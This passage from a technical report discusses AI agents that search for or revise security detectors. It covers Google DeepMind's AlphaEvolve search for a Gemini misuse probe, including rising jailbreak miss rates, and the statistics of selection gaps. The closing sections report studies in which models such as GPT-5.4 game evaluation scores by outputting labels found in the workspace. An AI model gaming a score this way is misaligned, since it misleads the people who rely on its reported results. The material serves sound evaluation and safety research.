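
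For code, an ordinary program can sometimes make the decision. In Li and colleagues' system, the language model writes a small test program around the suspicious code, and a conventional analyser determines whether the error can occur. Other checks reject test programs that restrict the inputs too much. The system dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. When GPT-5.5 received the analyser's results and made the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs and no more false alarms than the system had.

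Accuracy is a poor measure here too, because the safer system kept more false alarms and so scored only 71.0%, against 73.0% to 76.5% for the model judges.

SESAA could adopt simpler checks. Whenever an engineer confirms a vulnerability, the team could save that code as a test and reject any later repair that stops the query from flagging it. A program could also list every finding that a repair removes, including those without a ticket, for a person to review before the new query replaces the old one. The saved tests would cover only vulnerabilities already confirmed, so a team starting with no labels would still need an expert to examine a sample of the findings that the critic marks for removal.

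## Searching for a better misuse classifier for Gemini

Google DeepMind set an agent to rewrite the code of a classifier that reads what people type to Gemini, its language model, and flags requests for help with cyberattacks. SESAA had to revise its queries without labels, whereas Google DeepMind had thousands of labelled examples and an exact formula for the score. The result is still hard to judge from the score alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the search and reports error rates for nine separate test sets, which show what improved and what got worse.

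### What an activation probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers carry information about what the text means, and a small classifier can learn to read some of it. Such a classifier is called an activation probe. The simplest kind scores every token and takes the average:

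$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ is a list of weights learned from labelled prompts. The probe flags the prompt if $f$ is above a set threshold.

Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run on activations that Gemini already computes. Having a second language model read every prompt could double the cost of running the service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers with similar error rates.

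Averaging works badly on long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a short request for an attack buried in a large codebase barely changes the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If ten harmful tokens each get 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a prompt of 900,000.

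The search started from an attention probe that missed 87.88% of attacks hidden in long prompts. Training the same probe on long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.34% but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### How the search worked

They used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that the agent may rewrite, and an evaluator. The loop then runs like this:

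1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few other good ones as examples.
2. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes an edit.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and returns its scores.
4. The new program joins the database, and later rounds can build on it.

Keeping a pool of programs lets the search go back to an older design when a newer one stalls. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a version for Google's cloud customers, so companies outside Google can run such searches too.

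The search for a better probe generated and scored about 2,500 programs in one large run. Each program trained on short prompts only, and the evaluator then measured its errors on validation data that included some long prompts. The score was the largest of five weighted error rates, so lower was better:

$$E=\max\left(200\,P_{\text{ordinary}},\ 40\,P_{\text{long}},\ 6.7\,P_{\text{security}},\ 4\,M_{\text{short}},\ 4\,M_{\text{long}}\right)$$

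The three $P$ terms are false-positive rates on ordinary prompts, long harmless prompts and harmless questions about security. The two $M$ terms are miss rates, the shares of short and long attacks that the probe fails to flag. Ordinary prompts get the largest weight because almost everything people send to Gemini is harmless.

Only the largest term counts, so an edit that improves only the other terms does not improve the score. The starting probe's results on test data suggest that this pushed the search toward improving the long-attack term, which comes to about 3.5, while none of the other four is above 0.7. The formula had no term for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a forbidden request past a model's safeguards.

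Kramár and colleagues examined two of the evolved programs, one from early in the run and one from the end, and found that neither still used averaging. The early program takes the highest token score from each of several scoring units and combines these maximums with learned weights. The researchers had already designed a nearly identical method, MultiMax, by hand. The final program also uses the lowest scores, adds gates that scale each token's score, and penalises certain patterns in the weights during training.

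### The gain in the summary score

For the final comparison, Kramár and colleagues retrained every design 100 times with different random seeds. They kept each design's version with the lowest validation error and measured it on test data. The summary score, test error, is a weighted average over the nine test sets, with different weights from those used in the search.

Test error fell from 3.53% for the starting probe to 2.53% for the final evolved program. A hand-designed probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments, had an error of 2.64%. It computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. When the researchers simulated repeating the training and selection many times, the hand-designed probe beat the evolved program 51% of the time, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The evolved program beat the starting probe more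 than 96% of the time, so that improvement is probably real, at least on this measure.

Kramár and colleagues also report that, using the search's own weights, the search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one, meaning a perfect probe. But on the final measure, error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which is only 28% of the way to zero.

The choice of random seed also mattered a good deal. Kramár and colleagues report that the best of the 100 seeds gave the starting probe a test error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the best version of the evolved program. These best results could only be identified using the test data. The median errors differed more, at 2.9% for the evolved program and 3.8% for the starting probe.

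### Reading the error table by column

Here are the separate error rates, with a column for each probe:

| Test set | Starting probe | Early evolved program | Final evolved program | Hand-designed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| False positives: security questions | 10.07% | 8.05% | 5.37% | 6.71% |
| False positives: security conversations | 3.28% | 1.64% | 6.56% | 11.48% |
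| False positives: long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.11% | 1.72% | 1.23% |
| Misses: short attacks | 9.98% | 9.28% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Misses: attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Misses: attacks spread over a conversation | 35.91% | 33.20% | 32.05% | 26.25% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| Misses: new jailbreaks written by a language model | 43.39% | 28.07% | 27.61% | 42.46% |
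| Weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% | 2.64% |

Nearly all of the gains were in attacks hidden in long prompts, where the miss rate fell from 87.88% to 4.76%. That drop alone would have cut the test error by about 1.46 percentage points, but the total error fell by only 1.00 point, so the other eight rows combined got worse.

Most of that loss came from long harmless prompts. The starting probe flagged none of the 812 in the test set, and the final program flagged 14, which added about 0.75 points. It isn't clear whether the search was supposed to prevent this. The main text of the paper lists these false positives among the errors the search ignored, but the appendix gives them the weight of 40 in the formula above. Prompts in this test set average more than 900,000 tokens and are presumably rare in practice, yet they count as much as ordinary short prompts in the summary.

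The search did not optimize for catching known jailbreaks, and the miss rate on them rose from 2.40% with the starting probe to 42.28% with the early program. This added only about 0.70 points to the test error, and the improvement on long attacks more than offset it, so the overall error fell from 3.53% to 2.87%. Someone who watched only that summary score would have concluded that the classifier was getting better. The final program missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks, still nearly five times as many as the starting probe.

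Kramár and colleagues don't explain the increase. A stricter threshold is unlikely to be the main cause, because misses on short attacks stayed near 10%. Taking the highest score can't fully explain it either, because a hand-designed MultiMax probe missed only 5.17% of the same jailbreaks. The evaluator contained no jailbreaks, so the search didn't select against programs with this weakness, and the partial recovery by the end of the run may have been luck.

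A weighted average is also a poor guide in security because it is calculated for a fixed mix of attacks. Once attackers learn that known jailbreaks work 42% of the time, more of them will use those jailbreaks.

The evolved and hand-designed probes have almost the same test error, but they make different mistakes. On a million ordinary prompts, the evolved probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms and the hand-designed probe about 7,000. The evolved probe is also better at catching new jailbreaks, but the hand-designed probe misses far fewer known ones, so a company could reasonably prefer either.

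### How much depends on one weight

The test error weights false positives on ordinary and long harmless prompts at 50 each. The printed formula weights misses at 5, but the totals in the results table match a weight of 2. Recalculated with a weight of 5, the totals are 7.28% for the starting probe, 4.20% for the final evolved program and 4.24% for the hand-designed one, so the ranking stays the same.

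Giving misses less weight does change the ranking. In an earlier version of the study, reported in an appendix, Kramár and colleagues counted misses a fifth as heavily. With those weights, the starting probe scores 0.94% and both evolved programs score slightly worse, at 0.96%. The weights also favour a stricter threshold, at which the final evolved program missed 47.28% of known jailbreaks, compared with 1.65% for the starting probe.

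Kramár and colleagues sensibly raised the weight because the earlier one allowed too many misses. But whether the search improved the classifier depends on a number that people chose and later changed. To rely less on that number, a team could set a limit for each row, for example by rejecting any program that misses more than 5% of known jailbreaks, and use the summary only to rank the remaining programs. AlphaEvolve can already handle several scores at once.

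### How far the gain carries over

Another weakness of the long-prompt result is that the search used errors on long prompts to select which programs to keep, even though the evolved probe was trained only on short prompts. The fall in misses therefore doesn't show that the search can prepare a classifier for a kind of prompt it has no information about.

Kramár and colleagues argue that this did little to distort their results, because the evolved design also did well with a different language model on a varied set of public classification tasks. Its median score was 0.9833, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9834 for the attention probe that the search started from. This is decent evidence that the evolved design isn't narrowly fitted to Google's data, but it also suggests that the search brought no benefit on tasks without a long-prompt problem.

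Other evolutionary searches have produced programs that did worse on hidden tests. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. For competitive programming problems, they used private tests to rescore the programs that had set new public scores. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system's winning program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

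Giving the agent more information about the evaluator can help or hurt. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared searches that could read the evaluator's code, including its fixed test cases, with searches that could not. The task was to write signal-processing programs. On new kinds of signals, access to the evaluator's code raised one system's score by 0.066 and lowered the scores of two others by 0.020. Each set-up had only three runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Explaining the scoring rule to the agent while keeping the test cases hidden seems a sensible default.

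### Noise, and a failure that counted as success

Training a probe involves chance, so the same program gets a different score each time. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the large early drop in validation error came from the search "climbing randomness", or keeping programs that had scored well by luck. This would also help explain why the evolved programs improved less on the test data than the search's own curve suggested. To reduce the problem, the researchers had the evaluator train each program with several random seeds.

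In a related search, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the test attacks for their classifiers. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so some high-scoring candidates simply made the system fail. The researchers then changed the rule to count it as a failure. They say surprises like this were common.

Their advice follows from these experiences:

- Begin with a small run, and make later runs longer only after fixing what went wrong.
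- Train each candidate with several random seeds.
- Track extra metrics that the search doesn't optimise, and find out why they lag behind.
- Build an evaluator that can withstand a determined search for loopholes.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. Bäuerle and colleagues also built a similar precaution into AlphaEvolve's interface. Before an expensive search, the user runs the program and the evaluator in a sandbox, and a second agent checks the set-up for known ways to cheat. This should catch familiar mistakes early, but the paper adds that some problems only emerge during a long search.

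Adding the known jailbreaks to the evaluator would be an obvious next step, but the team would then need a different kind of attack for its independent check.

### Reading detector code that a search wrote

Late in the run, the best programs began to include comments about ideas like "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues attribute this to one of their prompts, in which they asked the language model for an idea nobody else would think of and added, "Make it crazy with a capital C". A reviewer who relied on those comments would learn very little about what the code does.

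The code was easier to understand than its comments. Kramár and colleagues summarise the final program in about a dozen lines of pseudocode that a machine learning engineer could follow easily. Before approving any evolved detector, a team could ask for a similar plain summary and have someone check it against the code. But a reader could not tell from the pseudocode that the program misses 11% of known jailbreaks. Reading the code can reveal a suspicious rule or an unexplained constant, but only testing will reveal a weakness spread across thousands of learned weights.

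Larger searches are harder to review. Bäuerle and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so nobody can read them all. Reviewers may not need to, because in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the others were dead ends. A reviewer could follow that short chain and compare each version with the one before.

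Some of the edits are churn, since about 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain. Programs for mathematical problems also grew, ending with about 1.3 times as many lines and 1.7 times as many numeric constants as they started with. In a detector, each extra constant may be a threshold that nobody has justified.

Pelleriti and colleagues also used a conventional optimiser to adjust the constants in programs taken from the middle of mathematical searches, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the full search's final result. A team might therefore get most of the benefit by stopping early and tuning a simpler program. But stopping early can be risky. In the search at Google, the early program was simpler than the final one and missed nearly four times as many known jailbreaks.

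Software can make review easier. According to Novikov and colleagues, a language model can grade each program for simplicity, and AlphaEvolve can include the grade in its scores or discard programs that fail. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that explains programs in words, compares versions, and lets the user merge promising programs or ban unwanted ones during the search. A security team could use it to remove a program as soon as its error on an important attack rises, but someone would still have to measure that error, because the interface can't show a weakness that nobody tested for.

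### What Google deployed

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings "directly informed" the probes that Google now uses to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design those probes use, and they chose the hand-designed probe for their further experiments, so the paper gives no evidence that Google deployed the evolved program.

Any probe in production probably works alongside other safeguards. The best results in the experiments came from using the hand-designed probe to classify the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower test error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the classifier. Their probes take only the user's text as input, and the researchers didn't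 test whether a probe could flag a harmful response while the model was still writing it.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a newer probe that does that. They trained it for a Reflection AI model, using over a million labelled passages from conversations and agent sessions. It updates its score at every token, in both the user's requests and the model's replies. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text caught 72.7%.

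People designed this probe without using an evolutionary search. Its architecture helped, and labels marking which part of a conversation is harmful very likely helped too. The comparison with Kimi K3 probably makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because the probe was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. In a replay of recorded attacks by outside testers, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The testers had been trying to get past the model's own safeguards and had no chance to adapt to the probe.

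## How repeated selection inflates the score an agent reports

In the search at Google, some programs survived because they had scored well by luck. The same can happen whenever an agent revises a detector until it reaches a target score, even if the agent follows every rule. The detector may reach the target because it is good or because the validation data happened to suit it. The selection gap is the difference between the score used to select a candidate and that candidate's score on held-out data.

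### How a 93% detector passes a 95% target

Suppose an agent has 500 labelled validation items and an instruction to stop at 95% accuracy. Suppose also that none of its edits help, so every candidate has a true accuracy of 93%, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar items. On 500 items, the score varies around 93% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times 0.07}{500}}\approx 0.011$$

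or about 1.1 percentage points. To reach 95%, a candidate has to make 25 mistakes instead of the expected 35. This happens by luck about 4% of the time.

But the agent doesn't stop after one candidate. If it tries 50 and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.04)^{50}\approx 0.87$$

The agent then reports the 95% it measured. On held-out data the detector would score about 93%, a selection gap of two points, so it would make 40% more mistakes than the reported score implies. If the agent ran all 50 candidates and kept the best, the winner's measured score would average about 95.6%.

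Real candidates are far from independent. An agent that moves a threshold or adds a feature usually leaves most of the detector unchanged, so the new version makes most of the same mistakes. If each pair of candidates shares half its mistakes, the chance of a lucky pass within 50 attempts falls to roughly 45%. If they share nine tenths, it is about 14%. Fifty identical copies would have a 4% chance, the same as a single candidate. An agent that switches between very different models is therefore more likely to get a lucky pass than one that makes small edits, although it may also be more likely to find a real improvement.

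More data helps a lot. With 5,000 items, the standard error is under 0.4 points, so a 93% detector would almost never score 95%. But recall depends only on the attacks, so a day of traffic with a million flows and 100 attacks provides just 100 items for measuring it. A detector that catches 70% of attacks has less than a 2% chance of catching at least 80 of those 100, but among 50 independent candidates of that quality, at least one will do so more than half the time.

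In practice some candidates are better than others. Selection tends to favor both real quality and scores raised by chance, so the winner's score is still too high on average.

### What the theory of reused test data permits

If someone fixes 50 detectors before scoring any of them, about 9,500 labelled items are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all 50 scores are within two percentage points of the truth. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, with a correction for making 50 comparisons. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that repeatedly revises a detector using its earlier scores, because those scores partly reflect quirks of the validation data.

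Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how much this dependence can inflate a score. An entrant in a prediction contest submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, with 50 random submissions on 500 items, the combined entry would score about 57% and the luckiest single submission about 55%, although the true accuracy of both is 50%. The combined entry's inflation grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions.

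Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the practical version, the required margin is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. Under the same kind of attack, the inflation depends only on the logarithm of the number of submissions. When they reran a real contest with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, the ranking was almost the same, so honest entrants would have lost little.

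The Ladder limits what an agent can learn from the validation data, but it can still accept a score that improved by chance. For two independent 93% detectors tested on 500 items, the margin is about 1.6 points, so the Ladder would accept a lucky 95% that followed an ordinary 93%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets developers reuse a held-out set. It compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The number of candidates it can score grows exponentially with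 the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The theorem's guarantee requires more than 30 million held-out items for 50 questions, a two-point tolerance and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. That figure covers the worst possible analyst, and ordinary use should need far fewer, but a team with 500 items can't rely on the guarantee. Many detectors, including those built from boosted trees, can also score almost perfectly on their own training data. Nearly every candidate would then exceed the threshold, and the budget would soon run out.

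### How well agents choose among their own solutions

Much of the evidence on how agents select models comes from MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle contests in which agents build models for images, text, tables and other data. These are not security tasks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to security pipelines.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which eight agents write programs in parallel, often building on earlier ones. The system splits the labelled data once. The agents use 80% for training. Separate code scores each program on another 10%, whose labels the agents never see, and these scores guide the search. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final program.

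Across 30 contests, the system's average rank was at the 71.8th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. When the agents made their own data splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems, the average rank was at the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72, so the extra two days did not improve it. In the paper's results table, the benefit of hidden, fixed evaluation is therefore 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

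Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that the system could have done about four percentile points better by choosing its final program on the real test data. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the program with the best test score is partly lucky. Choosing by the search score worked almost as well as choosing by the untouched 10%, and test results kept improving throughout the search. They conclude that the overfitting reported in earlier work was mostly evaluation noise, such as lucky splits and bugs in the scoring code. That is reasonable for these tasks, but the experiment changed the split, the secrecy of the labels and the scoring code at once, so the results don't establish which change mattered most.

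A less encouraging result comes from Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They compared ways of organising an agent's work on 29 contests, with the same language model and 24 hours for each. When the agent made many independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, the choice fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best attempt. In a single long session the shortfall was only 1.9 points. (This is the cost of picking the wrong candidate. It differs from the selection gap, which can be large even when all the candidates are equally good and the choice does no harm.)

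They then tried three ways of reducing the shortfall for independent attempts, with 12 hours for each:

| Set-up | Percentile of the chosen attempt | Percentile of the best attempt | Shortfall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt designs its own validation | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict written instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| All attempts start from one shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |
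| Hidden validation labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |

Hiding the validation labels reduced the shortfall by about one point but left less data for training. The best attempt got worse by two points, and the chosen attempt got worse by one point. The shared baseline reduced the shortfall most, largely because it made the best attempts worse. The intervals for the chosen attempts all overlap, and Brilliantov and colleagues say their statistical power is too low for strong conclusions. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether hidden validation helps or harms the final choice.

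Hidden evaluation improved results by 15 points in Meta's study but had no measurable benefit in the study of independent attempts. The most likely reason is that Meta's agents build on earlier programs, so a false score can affect many later rounds, while in independent attempts it could affect only the final choice. A revision loop for a detection script is closer to Meta's system, because each version usually starts from the previous one.

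Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the shortfall arises because independent attempts use different validation splits, which makes their scores hard to compare. The same problem may explain why solutions with better validation scores sometimes had worse test scores in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 895 solutions that two agents had written for 26 tasks, paired solutions to the same task, and discarded pairs with no clear winner. The solution with the better validation score also had the better test score in 72.2% of pairs. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs, and a language model that read the code and a description of the data, without running anything, was right in 61.5%.

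The worse solution had the higher validation score in more than a quarter of the comparisons. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to shifts between validation and test data. The agents used language models from 2025, and the pairs included rough intermediate versions, so the rate will not be the same for every loop. A team can measure its own rate with little effort by keeping old candidates and rescoring them on later data.

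### Why agents overfit less than feared

The worst cases in the theory assume someone who extracts all the information they can from the validation scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether ordinary agents behave similarly. They explain the lack of overfitting by arguing that a successful strategy usually has a short description. If a few words are enough to specify a model, those words can encode little about the quirks of a particular validation set.

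They ran the test on eight tasks, including census data, gene expression, image classification and language modelling:

1. An agent improves a model, seeing only its validation score after each attempt.
2. Whenever the score reaches a new high, a language model summarises the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. A fresh agent gets this summary and the training data, and builds the model again. It has no access to the validation data, the original code or the record of earlier attempts.

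The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 such points. In one language-modelling run, the agent had made about 30 non-standard choices, yet a 16-token summary preserved the performance. Without a summary, the fresh agent only matched the original agent's first attempt, so the short summaries carried useful information.

Bertran and colleagues also replaced the numerical score with a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model had beaten the best so far. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and urged them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models did more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. Rebuilding each model from a short summary flagged all 38, but also wrongly flagged six of the other 64. A security team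 could use the same test as an audit, which would require another agent run.

The agents also overfit little partly because the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, which left little room to gain from chance. Agents that write detection rules may well overfit more. None of the eight tasks involved writing rules, and rules may be harder to compress than training strategies. "Boosted trees with extra weight on rare classes" fits easily into 32 tokens, but a rule with two dozen exclusions for particular file paths does not, and each exclusion could fit a quirk of the validation data.

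### The same agent, run again

Chance also affects an agent's results before any selection takes place. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve the training code of one classifier that predicts whether an American flight will leave late. The study covered 584 runs. The main experiment paired three agents with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same prompt, data and computing budget.

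The measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. The starting code scored 0.7148. Among runs that kept to the data rules, the average scores of the six pairings were within 0.0095 of each other, but the typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107. When the researchers compared two agents on the same language model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling such agents apart reliably would take dozens of runs of each, and in some cases more than a hundred. If a security team's task is similar to this one, trying two agents once each and buying the one with the higher score means choosing mostly at random.

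Repeated runs are still useful for getting a better classifier. Keeping the best of three raised the median AUC by 0.0081. Choosing the best run by its score on the agents' evaluation data worked about as well as choosing it by the hidden test data, as expected given the small standard error with 100,000 flights in the evaluation set.

But both sets came from 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then ran the finished classifiers on a million flights from 2007, and only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained (0.0092 out of 0.0280). Of 446 classifiers, 33 did worse than the starting code, although none had done so on the 2006 test. The starting code scored slightly higher on the 2007 flights, so the later year was not simply harder. They didn't investigate the cause, but testing on a large held-out set from the same period as the training data had not revealed the problem.

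### Drift and attackers who adapt

Scores could easily fall further on security data than on airline data, because attackers change their behavior to evade classifiers. One of the Android malware classifiers that Haque and colleagues tested lost about half its F1 on apps from 2018 onwards, a much larger drop than the two-point selection gap in the worked example. No agent was choosing among candidates in that experiment, so it shows how a fixed detector decays but not how much of an agent's improvement would last.

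An agent can inflate its reported score further by keeping every edit that raises the score on this month's data. Some of those edits catch attacks in general, while others catch only one campaign or recognise only one month's software, and both kinds count equally toward the validation score.

Ordering the data by date helps only if the test period differs enough from the training period. Zaro's time-ordered test on CICIDS2017 was mild because the two periods were too similar, and leaving out whole attack families lowered detection far more. A test on the last day of a single recording is therefore much weaker than a test on traffic from several months later.

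Even a good time-ordered test uses attacks that people launched before the new detector existed. Malware developers who revise their code until public scanners miss it are also selecting repeatedly. Suppose each variant an attacker produces has a 7% chance of evading a detector. If the attacker can test 50 variants in private and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one evades it is about 97%. Real variants resemble each other, which lowers this figure, but the attacker also learns from each failure, which can raise it. Held-out recall is an average over past attacks, whereas a patient attacker sends a variant that has already evaded the detector in testing.

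### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a test set that nobody uses until the end, and then only once. In the worked example, the lucky 93% detector would have only a 4% chance of reaching 95% again on a fresh set of 500 items. The drawback is that the team can't use those labels for training or for choosing between candidates. If the detector fails, the test set can't be used again, because the agent's next revision would depend on the result.

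A time-ordered split puts the oldest data in the training set, later data in the validation set and the newest in the test set. This keeps the most recent attacks out of training, and those are often the ones a team most wants its detector to learn. The team can retrain on all the data after the test, but then it deploys an untested detector. It also has to wait for analysts to label recent traffic. But new traffic arrives every day, so the team can replace a used test set if it can pay for the labelling.

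A stricter stopping rule uses a confidence bound: the loop stops only when the data show with 95% confidence that the detector's true accuracy is at least 95%, not as soon as its score reaches 95%. If the agent has up to 50 attempts, the permitted 5% risk of error is divided equally among them. A detector would then need to score about 98% on 500 items, so the rule would also reject many detectors whose true accuracy is at least 95%.

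A cap on attempts makes the bound less demanding. The table shows how many labelled items a team needs if it wants a detector with a true accuracy of 96% to have an 80% chance of passing on a given attempt:

| Maximum attempts | Labelled items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 4,500 |
| 50 | 7,000 |
| 500 | 9,500 |

Raising the cap on attempts from 50 to 500 increases the data required by only about a third, so a team with plenty of labels can set a generous cap. Recall, however, is measured only on attacks, and few teams have thousands of those. With 100 attacks, a detector tested once has to catch 78 to establish a recall of 70%, while one chosen from 50 candidates has to catch about 84.

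These calculations hold only if the agent learns nothing from the test except whether it passed. Every answer before the first pass is then "fail", so the candidates can't adapt to the test items and the ordinary correction for 50 attempts remains valid. Dwork and colleagues use the same principle in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and limits how often the informative answer can occur. The agent can still get detailed scores and error messages from a separate validation set, but this requires labelling two sets.

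Telling the agent about each improvement gives it more guidance and requires wider error margins. With 5,000 items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the basic formula from Bertran and colleagues gives a margin of ±2.4 percentage points for the first model and ±4.7 for the seventh. With 500 items, the margins would be about ±7.5 and ±15 points. A tighter formula for classification can roughly halve these margins when accuracy is high, but 500 items would still be too few to distinguish 93% from 95%.

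All of these corrections depend on an accurate count of attempts. If an agent fails 50 times and someone restarts it with a new prompt and the same test set, the next attempt is number 51. The software that runs the test should keep the count, because an agent in a new session may have no record of earlier attempts.

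## Agents that raise the score without improving the model

Confidence bounds and attempt counts guard against lucky scores, but not against a script that copies the answers. If the agent's workspace contains a file of labelled flows, a few lines of code can output the labels as predictions and get a perfect score, however bad the classifier is. Score exploitation means raising the reported score by a shortcut like this, without improving the detector. Many papers call it reward hacking. An agent can also change the evaluator. Researchers tested both shortcuts in 2026, but none used security data.

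### Ten runs on census data

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, started with a small test in which an agent had to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. They gave it 600 records for training and 200 for evaluation, both with labels, and kept 200 more hidden. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs.

In each round, the agent wrote a complete Python script. The researchers' software ran the script, compared its predictions with the labels, and sent back the accuracy, the 95% target, and a request such as "Good, but push higher." A run ended after ten rounds or when the script reached 100% accuracy.

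All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the visible evaluation records by using the labels, while accuracy on the hidden records stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first used the labels in round 1.4 and Opus 4.6 in round 3.6, usually after a few ordinary attempts.

An agent could try thousands of legitimate versions of the script without reaching the 95% target by chance. A script with a true accuracy of 81% has a standard error of 2.8 points on 200 records, so 95% is five standard errors above its expected score. The agent also had to answer with code alone, so it could not report that the target was out of reach.

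One of GPT-5.4's scripts trains an ordinary ensemble of decision trees. Near the end, it checks whether the evaluation file has a label column and, if it does, outputs those labels as its predictions. Otherwise it uses the trained model. On live data, which has no labels, the script would run without errors at the trained model's accuracy. A reviewer who skimmed it would see a sensible classifier with a few odd lines.

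The prompt mentioned that the evaluation file contained labels and did not forbid using them. This leaves only a little room for misunderstanding, because a classifier is meant to predict labels that aren't already known.

### The same test on 34 tasks

Chen and colleagues then built AgentPressureBench from 34 past Kaggle contests, of which 10 use tables, 12 use text and 12 use images. Each task is a small code repository with a weak but working program. The agent can read and edit files and ask for an evaluation. A simulated user reports the score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The evaluation labels are again in the workspace, and a hidden set measures real quality.

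Thirteen models attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs. In 403 of these, or 30%, the agent exploited the score at least once, and this happened on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for the separate model families fit 403 much better.)

GPT models exploited the score in 61.0% of runs, Claude models in 27.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B in none. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1%, and the group averages imply a rate of about 15% for the older GPT-5.2.

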